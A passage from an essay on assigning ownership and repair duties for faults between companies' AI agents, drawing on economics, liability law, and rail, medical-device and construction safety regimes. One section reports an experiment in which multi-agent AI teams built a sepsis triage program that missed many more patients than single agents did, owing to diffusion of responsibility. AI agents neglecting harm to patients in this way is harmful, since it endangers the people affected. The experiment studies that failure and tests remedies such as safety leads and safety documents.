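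The companies may also fail to reach a bargain because they don't know who is liable. Coase pointed out that until they know this, they have no settled rights to trade. If A thinks a court would make B repair the fault without payment, A won't offer $6,000, and B won't start without it. Naming an owner gives the companies a starting point for a bargain, even if they name the one whose repair is more expensive.

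The carrier loses $36,000 a year, so it could pay B's entire $30,000 and still come out ahead. A could also make up B's shortfall, so A and the carrier may each wait for the other to offer. Coase observed that inside a single firm, an administrative decision replaces this bargaining.

### Putting the loss on one company

When bargaining costs too much, the usual answer is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it for the least money, as Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). In the example, that party is B. If B had to compensate everyone else, the duplicates would cost it $96,000 a year, so it would spend the $30,000 without being ordered to. B would also be free to find a cheaper repair than the ones in the request.

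The table shows what each company would do under different rules if it acted alone, with no side payments.

| Rule | Loss that A bears | Loss that B bears | Who repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $36,000 | $24,000 | Nobody |
| B liable, up to $5,000 | $36,000 at most | $29,000 | Nobody |
| B liable for everything | $0 | $96,000 | B |
| A liable for everything | $96,000 | $0 | A, for $20,000 more than B would spend |
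| A and B each bear half the total | $48,000 | $48,000 | B |
| A and B keep their own losses and split the carrier's | $54,000 | $42,000 | Either, but each gains more by waiting |

A cap on liability is a contract term that limits how much one company can owe another. With a cap of $5,000, B's own loss of $24,000 and its maximum liability come to $29,000, which is $1,000 less than the repair costs. B will pay the $5,000 and leave the fault in place. A cap slightly above $6,000 would reverse the decision. That is also the smallest payment that would have persuaded B in a bargain, since both the payment and the liability have to cover the gap between what B saves and what it spends. The general condition is that B repairs when

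own loss + the smaller of (the cap, everyone else's loss) > cost of repair.

A company negotiating a cap can use this condition to check whether the number still gives the other side a reason to repair. (How to word a cap is a matter for the contract.)

If B bears the whole loss, A loses nothing from duplicates, so it could shorten its timer to ten seconds and leave B with the extra cost. Making B fully liable therefore also requires a rule about how A's agent may resend orders.

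A court or a contract drafter may also be wrong about who can repair most cheaply. The $30,000 figure is B's own estimate, and B has a reason to exaggerate it. Calabresi and Douglas Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) suggests that when the cheapest avoider is unclear, the loss should fall on the party that can most easily pay someone else to prevent it. That favours a marketplace or an integrator, which already has contracts with both sides. If the loss falls on A by mistake, the damage is limited as long as A can hire B. A would pay up to $50,000 to avoid doing the work itself, and B, with its losses now covered by A, would accept anything over $30,000.

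### Dividing responsibility among the agents

Other proposals give each agent a share of the responsibility instead of choosing one party. The most exact is in Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, which deals with chains in which a principal agent passes a task to another agent, which may pass part of it on again. Each handover has a delegation degree α between 0 and 1, the fraction of decision authority that it transfers. The accountability weight of agent j in a chain of k agents is

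w_j = α₁ × α₂ × … × α_j × (1 − α_{j+1}), and for the last agent w_k = α₁ × α₂ × … × α_k.

Each agent is responsible for the authority it received and did not pass on. Sun intends auditors to use the weights after an incident to see which agent bears the largest share of responsibility. According to a lemma in the paper, the weights always sum to one.

The agents' weights add up to α₁, the share of its authority that the principal passes on, but the published proof gives the sum as 1. Suppose the principal passes on 0.8 of its authority and the first agent passes on 0.5 of what it receives. The first agent's weight is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 and the second agent's is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves 0.2 unassigned. The sum is α₁ for a chain of any length because the intermediate terms cancel. So the lemma holds only when the principal gives away all its authority.

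The missing 0.2 is the share the principal kept, and the lemma becomes true if the principal gets its own weight, w₀ = 1 − α₁. Without it, an auditor who noticed that the weights summed to 0.8 and scaled them up to 1 would assign half the responsibility to each agent and none to the principal that set the task.

Sun also gives an upper limit on any one agent's weight, which is 0.96 in this example. The proof has a faulty step that would cap the first agent's weight at 0.16, when it is actually 0.4. The limit still holds, because no weight can exceed the largest delegation degree in the chain. This version of the paper contains a plan for experiments but no results.

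Even with the correction, the weights wouldn't determine who repairs the link between A and B, because they describe a hierarchy and neither company delegated anything to the other. More importantly, A, B and the carrier already bear all the losses from the duplicate orders (37.5%, 25% and 37.5% respectively), yet nobody repairs the link.

A complete division of the loss leads to a repair only if at least one company's share exceeds its own cost of repair. B, whose repair would cost $30,000, will act alone only if it bears more than 31.25% of the loss. A, whose repair would cost $50,000, must bear more than about 52%. A formula based on delegated authority does not include these costs. If both companies' shares exceed their thresholds, each has a reason to repair but a stronger reason to let the other do it.

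The weights are also assigned to individual agents, while the fault lies in how two agents combine. A repair such as adding a shared order number can't be divided by weight. The weights are useful for dividing the bill once somebody has chosen who will make the repair. If a principal and two agents had weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, their owners could pay $6,000, $12,000 and $12,000 towards a $30,000 repair.

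### Why two half-owners do less than one

A and B might decide to own the interface jointly and share whatever they save. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) shows why this weakens the effort on both sides. In its model, the members of a team divide their joint result. Each member chooses how much effort to make and can observe the result, but not anyone else's effort.

Let x be the joint result in dollars, a_i member i's effort, and v_i(a_i) what the effort costs that member. The best outcome for the team requires each member to keep working until the last bit of effort costs as much as it adds:

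∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i).

But a member who receives s_i(x) of the result stops earlier, where

s_i′(x) × ∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i).

Both conditions can hold only if s_i′(x) = 1 for everyone, which means every member receives the whole of each extra dollar. This is impossible for a team of two or more, because the members' shares of a dollar add up to one dollar.

This argument works only for sharing rules that change smoothly with the result. Border's (2004) notes, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, give a fuller proof that covers other rules. Nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each member. But the joint result falls only by what one member failed to do, so the cuts would have to add up to more than the money lost.

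In the example, suppose an hour of B's time costs $60 and prevents $100 of failures. B bears a quarter of the losses, so it would save $25 and won't spend the hour. If A and B shared the savings equally, B would save $50 and still wouldn't spend the hour.

One remedy is to pay each member a fixed bonus if the team reaches its best result and nothing if it falls short, with the bonuses adding up to less than the result is worth. A and B could imitate this by leaving deposits with a third party, which keeps both if duplicates exceed an agreed number. The third party would then have a real function, but it would also profit from failure, and B could lose its deposit because A was careless. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that the remedy doesn't generally produce the best effort when the members dislike risk.

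More importantly here, the theorem assumes that only the joint result is visible, but a test can show directly whether B's agent sends a receipt within five seconds. A contract can pay B for passing that test, regardless of the total number of duplicates. The theorem applies better to upkeep that no test measures, such as noticing that the other company's agent has started to behave differently, or warning the other company before an update. For that work, a single owner that bears most of the loss has a stronger incentive than two owners that share it.

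Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives another reason to prefer one owner. Adding a second person to a task has a fixed cost because both people then need an incentive to do it well. Holmström suggests that this may partly explain why organisations make individuals responsible. The result is about employees and depends partly on simplifying assumptions, so experiments are needed to test whether AI agents also do better when one of them is named as owner.

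The lecture also bears on which team within a company should do the job. Holmström and Paul Milgrom found that when some tasks are easy to measure and others hard, a company can benefit from giving them to different people, with strong financial incentives only for the tasks that are easy to measure. Otherwise, people neglect the others. B can easily count the orders its agent processes, but it is much harder to measure how well somebody looks after the link with A. If B gives the link to a team with a bonus for order volume, the team will have little time for it, and duplicate orders will increase the team's bonus.

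### Who decides what the contract leaves out

A company with a duty to repair can do little if it has no say over the interface. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish the specific rights that a contract lists from residual rights, which cover everything it doesn't mention. Listing every right is expensive, so it may be better for one party to buy all the residual rights, which is how they define ownership. But the other party then loses those rights, and its work suffers.

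A company that has already spent money on a repair is in a weaker bargaining position. Suppose A promises informally to contribute $10,000 to B's repair. B builds a receipt that only A's agent can use, and A then refuses to pay. B has spent $30,000 to save $24,000 and can't get the money back. If B foresees this, it won't start the repair. A written contract that ties payment to the closure test solves the problem for this repair, because both companies can describe it in advance. Nobody can yet describe the repair that next year's model update will require, so somebody needs the right to make decisions about that repair when it comes.

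In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Oliver Hart and John Moore argue that this right should go to the party whose investment in the relationship matters more, because holding it strengthens that party's incentive to invest and weakens the other's. In the duplicate orders case, much depends on how B's agent recognises and records an order, which again favours B. But Hart and Moore's test and Calabresi's can give different results. If A did most of the work of adapting the link whenever either agent changed, Hart and Moore's reasoning would give A the final say over the message format, while Calabresi's would still put the loss from duplicates on B. The agreement between A and B would then have to assign control of the format separately from responsibility for the loss, and let B object to format changes that raise its costs.

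Holmström later criticised this theory in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1998). Taken literally, the theory explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do, and it implies that each asset should be owned separately, whereas real firms own nearly everything they use. The theory is therefore a better guide to who should control one link between agents than to whether a marketplace should control hundreds of them.

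Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply the same theory to AI agents that work inside a user's account on someone else's platform, such as a shopping agent logged into a store. They ask who should decide whether the agent may enter. Under platform control, the platform can refuse any agent, while under user control, the user can bring in any agent. Under what they call certified delegation, the platform must admit any agent that meets a published risk standard but may refuse others.

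In their model, the user, the agent's provider and the platform each invest before they bargain over the proceeds. Each party then receives its Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the possible coalitions. If the platform can refuse entry, the user and provider can achieve nothing without it, so they expect a smaller share and invest less. If the user has control, the user and provider can achieve something without the platform, but the provider has too little reason to reduce risks that fall on the platform and on outsiders.

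Zhang and Xu ran simulations with parameters they chose for illustration, so the results are not estimates for any real platform. The provider's ideal investment was 1.89 units. It invested 1.01 under platform control, 1.08 under user control and 1.96 under certified delegation, and these arrangements lost 19.5%, 17.5% and 9.5% of the total benefit compared with the ideal. Certified delegation did best in 13 of 14 variants of the model. However, the best standard required more investment than the provider would have made on its own, so it might need a subsidy or a bond.

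The simulations are better evidence for protecting access than for any claim about preventing failures. In the shopping illustration, $3.73 billion of the gain came from greater productive investment and only $0.05 billion from lower risk. The model also treats capability and compliance as a single investment, so it doesn't cover a provider that improves one and neglects the other.

Their reasoning still suggests a limit on B's powers as interface owner. If B could shut out A's agent at will, A would have little reason to spend money adapting its agent to B's system. B should be able to refuse an agent that fails a published test, for example because it resends orders without an order number, but not an agent that is merely inconvenient. Zhang and Xu see a similar danger when platforms certify agents themselves. A platform knows its own system best, but it may use safety requirements to raise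 rival agents' costs, so Zhang and Xu prefer independent auditors where the platform competes with the agents it admits.

They also say that the agent's provider should be responsible for actions outside its authority and for missing logs, the platform for arbitrary exclusions and negligent security, the user for malicious instructions, and the certifier for grossly negligent reviews. They acknowledge that the model doesn't produce this list. The list rests on the principle that whoever can best prevent, monitor or control a risk should be responsible for it, which is close to Calabresi's principle.

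The duplicate orders don't fit the list well. A's agent stayed within its authority and kept its logs, and B excluded nobody and had no security lapse. One of their certification requirements comes closer because it makes agents follow retry rules. To enforce it, somebody would have to specify how long A's agent must wait before retrying, and would find that B sometimes takes 45 seconds to reply.

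### One change for twenty pairs

Suppose 20 pairs of companies use the same protocol and have the same fault at the same cost. Together they lose $1.92 million a year. Separate repairs at B's price would cost $600,000. The protocol steward could instead require every order to carry an order number and receiving agents to discard repeats. That would cost $90,000 in total, or $4,500 per pair, and would also cover lost confirmations.

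The protocol change costs the same as separate repairs for three pairs and less for four or more, assuming the $90,000 includes installation. If each pair had to spend more than an additional $25,500 to install the new version, separate repairs would be cheaper even for all 20 pairs.

The steward can make the cheapest repair but loses nothing from the duplicates, so the reasoning about liability doesn't carry over easily. A volunteer body with no money won't respond to a large liability as B would, and it may stop maintaining the standard. The companies would have to give it the money for the repair. No company loses $90,000 from a single pair. Any three of the buyers together lose $108,000, but each would prefer that three others paid. Bargaining also costs more with 40 companies than with two.

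A carrier might break the deadlock by paying for the whole protocol change. If one carrier serves three of the pairs, it loses $108,000 a year and can't repair any of the agents itself, so it would gain by paying. A party that can't change an interface can still be the best one to fund its repair.

The right owner therefore depends on how widely a fault is shared. If it affects only A and B, the owner should be B, provided that B bears more than $6,000 of the others' losses or receives that much towards the repair. If it affects all 20 pairs, the steward should make the change, provided that somebody pays for it. Each pair still needs an owner for its own link, because a new version of the standard won't stop duplicates until both companies have installed it.

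## What happens when an owner is named

The case for giving an interface a single owner has so far come from theories about people and firms. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested a similar idea on AI agents within one organisation. They compared teams in which one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole system with teams in which no agent was. Railways, hospitals and building sites have had rules for years that make somebody responsible for hazards that several organisations share, but those rules were written for people.

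### Nine agents and 28 patients

Earlier work had found that a team of agents can behave less safely than a single agent running the same model, and Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to know why. In their basic team, a manager agent divided a programming job into eight parts and gave each to a different coder agent. All nine agents ran on the same model and shared one set of files. The coders could edit any file, while the manager could only read them. The agents could not message each other directly.

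One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 more, of which 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program can meet both goals, because catching 95% of the 28 cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to reduce spending.

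The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program catches. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each condition about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models. The team scored lower than a single agent that did the whole job, by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. The 59-point gap means missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was only about 5 points with Opus 4.1 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6, so better models did not solve the problem.

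### A safety lead and a safety document

The researchers then tried various changes to the team. In one, the manager appointed one of the eight coders as safety lead. The lead had to make sure that the finished system met the safety goal, and could change any file to fix a problem. In another, before dividing up the work, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required of the whole system, and every coder received a copy.

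The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the basic team, averaged over the five models. A gain of 0.1 means the share of sepsis cases caught rose by 10 percentage points. The last two columns come from an analysis of three behaviours: testing the whole system, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team | Gain left after allowing for the three behaviours | Share explained |
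|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.241 | 0.039 | 84% |
| Group chat | 0.125 | 0.032 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 0.264 | 0.064 | 76% |
| Safety document | 0.152 | 0.144 | 6% |
| Lead and document | 0.318 | 0.120 | 62% |

The results varied widely between models. The lead raised the score by 0.789 with Mythos Preview and made no difference with Opus 4.1. The lead and the document together improved the score with all five models, and only this combination reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. The combination also held up in the bad runs, not only on average.

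A safety lead might help simply because its instructions mention safety. To allow for this, Srinivasan and colleagues compared the teams with two versions of a single agent, one of which had two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. The gains involve a tradeoff, because the two goals conflict. A program that catches more cases will generally treat more patients and cost more.

### Testing, noticing and fixing

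The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for when each member of a group does less about a problem because somebody else might deal with it. Here it means that an agent fails to prevent a harm in a team that it would have prevented working alone. A coder with one module to write may never run the whole program, and if it does notice the program missing patients, it may decide that the fault is outside its assignment.

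A language model read the transcripts of every run and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. The model had to quote the transcript for each positive finding.

A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the safety lead's effect passed through three intermediate steps: getting agents to test, notice and fix. On average, teams with a safety lead scored 0.264 higher than basic teams. If the lead helped by changing these behaviours, the advantage should shrink among runs in which the agents behaved alike. Allowing for testing reduced it to 0.197, adding noticing reduced it to 0.182, and adding attempts to fix reduced it to 0.064. The three behaviours therefore account for 76% of the gain, and adding attempts to fix produced more than half of that reduction.

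The gain from the safety document fell only slightly, from 0.152 to 0.144. The document did not make agents test or notice more. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made each coder more cautious within its own module, which would explain why it helps even when there is a safety lead.

These percentages are weaker evidence than the gains. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the gains. They only observed the behaviours, and they say the percentages are not causal estimates. The model that read the transcripts also knew each run's final score. The researchers told it not to reason backwards from the score, but knowing the score could still have made the behaviours and scores look more closely linked than they were.

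### When every agent is responsible

Srinivasan and colleagues also tested other arrangements, but none reliably closed the gap. They had coders submit their work to a dedicated reviewer, to each other or to the manager, and then repeated all three versions with instructions to review the safety of the whole system. A group chat raised the score substantially with Mythos Preview, by 0.542, but slightly lowered it with Opus 4.6, and its average gain was not statistically significant.

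The researchers also told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any safety problem it saw, whatever the source. This didn't reliably work either, although each coder then had much the same job and the same access to the files as the safety lead. The main difference was that eight agents had the responsibility instead of one. This outcome resembles Holmström's result about half-owners, but it doesn't test his theory because these agents had no money at stake.

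In another variant, coders had to report any safety concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. This was also ineffective. Of these arrangements, it is probably the closest to a company asking its staff to report problems with a supplier's agent, and it can only work if somebody notices the problem.

### Weaker results on other tasks

In the second programming job, the agents built a news recommender. It had to choose 50 articles out of 90, keep misinformation to 5% of the list, and attract at least 5 million views. Again, no program could meet both the misinformation limit and the view target, because even the 50 most popular articles had only about 4.3 million views in total, and 72% of them were misinformation. With each of four models, the team scored 12 to 17 points below a single agent, but with Mythos Preview, which had shown the largest gap on the sepsis task, it scored only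 3 points below. A company can't predict how a team will behave from how the same model behaves alone, or from how a team behaved on a different job.

The safety lead alone produced a gain of 0.015 on this task, which is not distinguishable from zero. The document produced a gain of 0.053 and the two together 0.085, compared with 0.124 for a single agent. Diffusion of responsibility also explained much less. The three behaviours accounted for 23% of the combined gain, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Agents in the basic team noticed harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, so a lead would have had few chances to act.

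In the third set of tasks, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients. Some requests were harmless, such as managing waste at a car plant, and others were harmful, such as evading sanctions. Instead of a safety lead, some teams had an ethics lead, who stood outside the normal chain of command and had authority over the team. A language model scored the ethics of each final proposal from 1 to 7. With Opus 4.1, teams without an ethics lead scored clearly below a single agent. Teams with one scored above a single agent, and adding a safety document raised their scores further. There was also a gap between teams and single agents with Opus 4.7, but the gap was smaller with the other three models, so an ethics lead had less to correct.

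### The lead could edit any file

In the experiment, the safety lead could change anybody's work, which is the most important limit on applying the results to A and B. An interface owner at B can't edit A's agent, and A is unlikely to allow it. The agents in the experiment also all shared one set of goals and ran on models from one developer. A and B may use models from different developers, and their goals may differ, since B may record each duplicate order as a sale.

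An interface owner could still do some of what the lead did. It can know that one purchase must produce one order, and if both companies supply test copies of their agents, it can run them together and notice the duplicate orders. But it can fix only its own end, and the mediation analysis suggests that much of the lead's contribution came from attempting fixes.

The safety document is easier to use across companies because nobody needs access to another company's files to write or read one. A and B could give the same one-page requirement to the people who maintain each agent. But in the experiment, a document alone gave modest gains that varied between models.

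Two of the arrangements suggest that an owner who can't make a repair needs the right to demand one, as well as a way to hear about problems, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differ. The manager who received the coders' reports couldn't edit files, and that arrangement failed. The ethics lead had authority over the other agents, and that arrangement succeeded with Opus 4.1. A communications agent wrote the proposals, so the ethics lead presumably worked largely by giving instructions.

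A proper test would put the two agents' files in separate workspaces and let the lead send repair requests but not edit. Shekkizhar and colleagues separated their agents but didn't appoint an owner, while Srinivasan and colleagues appointed an owner without separating the agents. Until someone combines the two designs, the best evidence on owners who can't edit the other side's files comes from industries where this has long been normal.

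### Railways: whoever makes the change

On European railways, separate companies may run the trains, manage the track and maintain the wagons. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) assigns responsibility for shared risks to the "proposer" of a change, typically the company that wants to make it. The proposer is responsible because it is making the change, even if another company could control the risks more cheaply.

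The companies concerned must work together to find and manage the hazards at each interface that the change affects, and the proposer coordinates them. The proposer keeps a record showing who is in charge of controlling each hazard. It also decides who will carry out each safety measure, but only if the companies concerned agree, and it can't give a company a task outside that company's control.

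If a company can't itself take a measure needed to control a hazard, it may transfer the hazard to another company that agrees to accept it. The first company can mark the hazard as controlled only when the other company has assessed the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on a solution. Under this rule, A could not close the matter of the duplicates just by sending B a complaint.

Anyone who finds that a safety measure is inadequate must tell the proposer, who tells the company responsible for the measure. That company must then warn everyone affected, including users of other systems that it knows rely on the same measure. If B had such a duty, it would also have to warn its other customers about a fault found with A.

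When the companies can't agree, the proposer must find a solution. The regulation doesn't let it overrule the others, but the proposer can use contracts to make its suppliers take part, and it can alter or drop the change it proposed. It has a reason to persist because it must sign a declaration that all identified hazards are under control, and an independent assessor must examine its work.

Suppose B's agent used to confirm every order within 20 seconds, and B then installed a new model that takes up to 45. B would be the proposer, and before switching it would have had to ask A what slower confirmations would do. If both agents had behaved as they do now from the start, the relevant change would be the decision to connect them, and whichever company set up the link would be the proposer. The rule is less useful when a fault appears though nobody has changed anything, for example because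 the number of orders has grown.

The full procedure applies only to "significant" changes, and the proposer decides which ones qualify. The proposer has to consider how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, whether the company can monitor and reverse it, and whether recent small changes add up to a large one. A longer confirmation time could easily look insignificant to B.

The European Union Agency for Railways reviewed the method in *Report on the Return of Experience (REX)* (Jovicic, 2018). Fewer than 5% of changes counted as significant. Many of the rest were probably minor, but Jovicic warns that a shortage of qualified risk experts encourages companies to keep classifying safety-related changes as insignificant. A large majority of companies had difficulty with the method, and only a small minority understood it well and applied it correctly.

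The review nevertheless concluded that the method was effective and needed no urgent revision, because the companies that applied it well had good experiences. This is weak evidence, since those companies already tended to be better at managing risk and might have done well under another method. Also, only 38 of the 115 bodies the agency surveyed replied. About half of the national safety authorities didn't reply, although the law required them to help, and the agency had no power to make them.

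The regulation dates from 2013 and was amended in 2015. The European Union Agency for Railways describes it as the method that proposers must apply.

### Hospitals: an agreement, with the hospital behind it

A hospital may connect a monitor from one manufacturer and a pump from another to a network that also carries its email. Each device can work as designed and still fail in combination with the others. The IEC's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2010), the first edition of IEC 80001-1, was written for networks where no single manufacturer takes responsibility for the whole, so it is the closest of the three regimes to the position of A and B, except that the hospital acts as an integrator.

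The first edition requires the organisation accountable for the network, such as the hospital, to appoint a risk manager, who may be an employee or an outside contractor. It also introduces the responsibility agreement, defined as one or more documents that together fully set out the responsibilities of everyone involved. The agreement may be a contract. (How to draft such a document for two agents is a separate matter.)

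The current edition, the IEC's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2021), keeps both ideas. A hospital may assign responsibility for managing risk to a supplier or a group of hospitals, and must record shared responsibility in a responsibility agreement. But the hospital remains accountable for the process, even if the supplier does the work badly.

The clauses that assign these roles don't contain a procedure for disagreements. Instead, the hospital remains accountable for whatever the suppliers leave unresolved. It also has some power over suppliers, since its top management must authorise each deployment and can withhold approval until somebody has accepted each task. That power is greatest before the hospital connects a device and weakens once staff depend on the device.

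It is hard to say whether the standard works. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device companies, reviewed it and found many requirements too abstract or too complicated to help a hospital. For example, a hospital can't easily show that it has complied with a duty to ensure a communication mechanism. The reviewers thought older editions were much more helpful. They sell advice on the subject, so they have an interest in calling the standard difficult, but their example is fair. Their criticism is of the text and doesn't show whether hospitals with responsibility agreements have fewer failures than those without.

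The 2021 edition is current. It isn't a harmonised standard in Europe, so complying with it carries no special weight as proof that a hospital has met its legal duties. The supporting guidance, ISO's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2014), explains how to write a responsibility agreement that covers the network from installation to removal, and includes a chart of who does what. Its status is unclear because Estonia's standards catalogue lists it as withdrawn from 9 December 2024, while an Australian government catalogue still lists it as active. A company that wants to borrow from it should check whether a replacement exists.

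A and B can use the idea that an owner may delegate the work but remain accountable. If B were the interface owner, it could pay a contractor to watch the link, and A would still know to call B. The hospital also buys from every supplier on the network and chooses what to connect. That advantage is harder for A and B to copy because they have no third party in that role.

### Building sites: duties that match each company's power

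OSHA's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999), a directive from the US federal workplace safety agency, lets the agency cite more than one employer for the same hazard at a shared worksite. The policy describes four roles, and a company can have several at once. The table applies these roles to the duplicate orders. This is only an analogy, since the policy protects workers from injury and the duplic  orders cost money.

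| Role | OSHA's definition | In the duplicate orders |
|---|---|---|
| Creating employer | Caused the hazard | A and B together |
| Exposing employer | Has employees who are exposed to the hazard | A, B and the carrier, which all lose money |
| Correcting employer | Has the job of correcting the hazard | Nobody, until a contract assigns the job |
| Controlling employer | Supervises the site and can correct hazards or make others do so | Nobody, though a marketplace might if there were one |

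The last two rows show what is missing between A and B. In the meantime, a company should follow the duties of an exposing employer, which must correct the hazard if it can. Otherwise, it must ask the creating or controlling employer to correct it, warn its own employees, and take reasonable alternative measures to protect them. In extreme cases, it must take them off the job.

OSHA gives the example of a cleaning subcontractor whose employees work around a large hole in a factory floor. The subcontractor has no authority to install guardrails, and the factory refuses its request to install them. The subcontractor is still at fault if it could have given its workers personal fall protection and didn't. In another example, an electrical subcontractor does enough by repeatedly asking the general contractor to cover exposed steel bars and sending its workers by a different route in the meantime.

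The policy therefore deals with disagreement by requiring each company to act whether or not the others cooperate. If B refused to send faster receipts, A would still have to do what it reasonably could, perhaps by having a clerk check every resent order. Having an accurate log would no longer be enough to excuse A. The carrier, which can't change either agent, would have to report the duplicates and could hold back deliveries that look like repeats.

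In a recent case described in *D.C. Circuit Ruled on Exposing Employer Defenses in Multi-Employer Worksite Case* (Rath and Idzik, 2026), an oil company hired three contractors to work on a well. A crew from one of them, TCP, noticed rising pressure and alerted the site's safety supervisor, who ordered the crews to release the pressure. Another contractor opened one valve without closing a second. A corroded pipe burst and lashed about, killing or severely injuring three workers. TCP argued that it hadn't created the hazard, didn't control the pressure release and had reported the problem. The court still ruled against TCP because it controlled where its own employees stood and could have kept them back.

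A company that disputes a citation can go to an administrative judge, then a review commission, then a federal appeals court. This can take years. An inspector saw a roofer without fall protection on a site in Georgia in March 2019, and the appeals court upheld the resulting citations in February 2026. Companies that lose money every month to a faulty interface would need a quicker procedure.

Holding Fama Construction, the contractor in that case, responsible for its roofers' safety violations did not end them. In an earlier ruling, *Fama Construction, LLC v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit observed that Fama regularly hires roofers who "regularly violate" safety regulations. One company's record can't show whether the policy reduces accidents overall, since other contractors may have become more careful, and neither the Fama rulings nor the TCP case measures that.

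The directive has been in force since 1999. Safety+Health's *Workplace exposure* reports that it replaced an unclear informal policy and has survived many court challenges. Its legal basis can still be challenged in some courts. Rath and Idzik (2026) explain in *Eleventh Circuit Considered Economic Feasibility Defense for Employer's Alleged Failure to Supervise* that the court in the 2026 case did not decide whether the policy was valid, because Fama had not raised that objection before the review commission.

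### How companies avoid being the one in control

When a duty depends on control, companies have a reason to take less control. Bloomberg Law's *Multi-Employer OSHA Citation Appeal Meets Eleventh Circuit Doubt* (2025) reports that Fama argued it was "merely a matchmaker" between builders and roofing crews. The government replied that Fama's managers had admitted they had control over the crews, though they seldom used it. It also said Fama had limited its involvement, probably to avoid liability. The review commission agreed that Fama was the controlling employer. Rath and Idzik explain that the appeal court then considered only Fama's defence that it couldn't afford a supervisor. The court rejected that defence because Fama had assumed there was no other way to protect the workers.

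The trade magazine Roofing Contractor describes a case in which a judge threw out fines against another company after finding no evidence that the company had ever supervised, inspected or visited a building site. The government could have argued that the company was a controlling employer, but it offered no proof of control.

OSHA tries to limit this by looking at what a company can do as well as what its contract says. In one of its examples, a construction manager's contract says the manager has no authority over safety, but the manager sets the schedule, and a subcontractor asks to start later so that another firm can install guardrails first. The manager counts as a controlling employer because its decision determines whether the subcontractor's workers will be at risk. A firm that only reports violations to the site's owner and makes payments does not count as one.

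The same problem would arise for a marketplace that connects buying and selling agents. A marketplace that can reject an order for lacking an order number looks like a controlling employer, while one that only passes messages on looks more like a matchmaker. If marketplaces were responsible only when they had such a check, they would have a reason not to build one. Basing responsibility on something a marketplace can't easily give up, such as the commission it takes on each order, would avoid this.

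## Writing repair duties into contracts

A and B can use an interface agreement to assign the job of correcting the duplicate orders. This is a contract or annex that sets out who maintains, monitors, changes and repairs an interface. Many companies that run agents already have a contract with the supplier of the agent or its model, which limits what they can promise each other.

### What AI suppliers promise

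*Agentic AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Clifford Chance, argues that suppliers of AI agents largely control how the agents behave while their customers carry the risk. Suppliers typically provide the software "as is", exclude lost profits and lost data, and cap their total liability at the fees the customer has paid. If they agree to cover claims by outsiders, they usually cover only those about intellectual property. The article's examples of harm that these terms leave uncovered include an agent sending incorrect orders to a business's suppliers, which is close to A's position. Older contracts may also give the customer no right to see the agent's logs, suspend it in real time or have the supplier remedy a problem.

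The article is written for customers and doesn't count contracts, but published terms support parts of it. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools as they stood in February 2026. Anthropic's consumer terms capped its total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid. Cursor, Replit and JetBrains required users to cover the company's losses from certain claims. OpenAI offered business customers some protection against claims over outputs, unless they had disabled or ignored relevant safety features. Large customers may negotiate better terms than these standard ones.

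Suppose A pays its agent's supplier $12,000 a year, and their contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees. A could then recover at most a third of the $36,000 it loses to duplicates. The supplier itself loses nothing from the duplicates, so the contract gives it no financial reason to make a repair that costs more than $12,000.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for business customers, states that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". The guide divides the work by who operates each component. A company that runs an agent on its own systems manages the agent's credentials and access, while the provider supplies the model. If the provider runs the agent, it takes on more of the security work, but the customer still decides what the agent may do and when it needs approval. OpenAI has an interest in customers accepting responsibility,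 though the division by component is practical. If A rents an agent that a provider runs, however, the 30-second timer may be in the provider's software, and A can promise B a longer wait only if its contract with the provider lets it demand one.

Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a law firm's article from September 2026, presents customers' and vendors' arguments about liability when vendors use AI to do contracted work. Customers argue that the vendor chose the AI and is best placed to test its output. Vendors reply that the output depends on the customer's data and that unlimited liability is out of proportion to their fees. The firm reports that the market hasn't settled on one approach. It recommends making the vendor responsible for meeting the specification and the customer responsible for its own data and its use of the result. Correction would be the first remedy for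 ordinary defects, which would stay under the general liability cap. Specific risks, such as data protection, could have higher caps.

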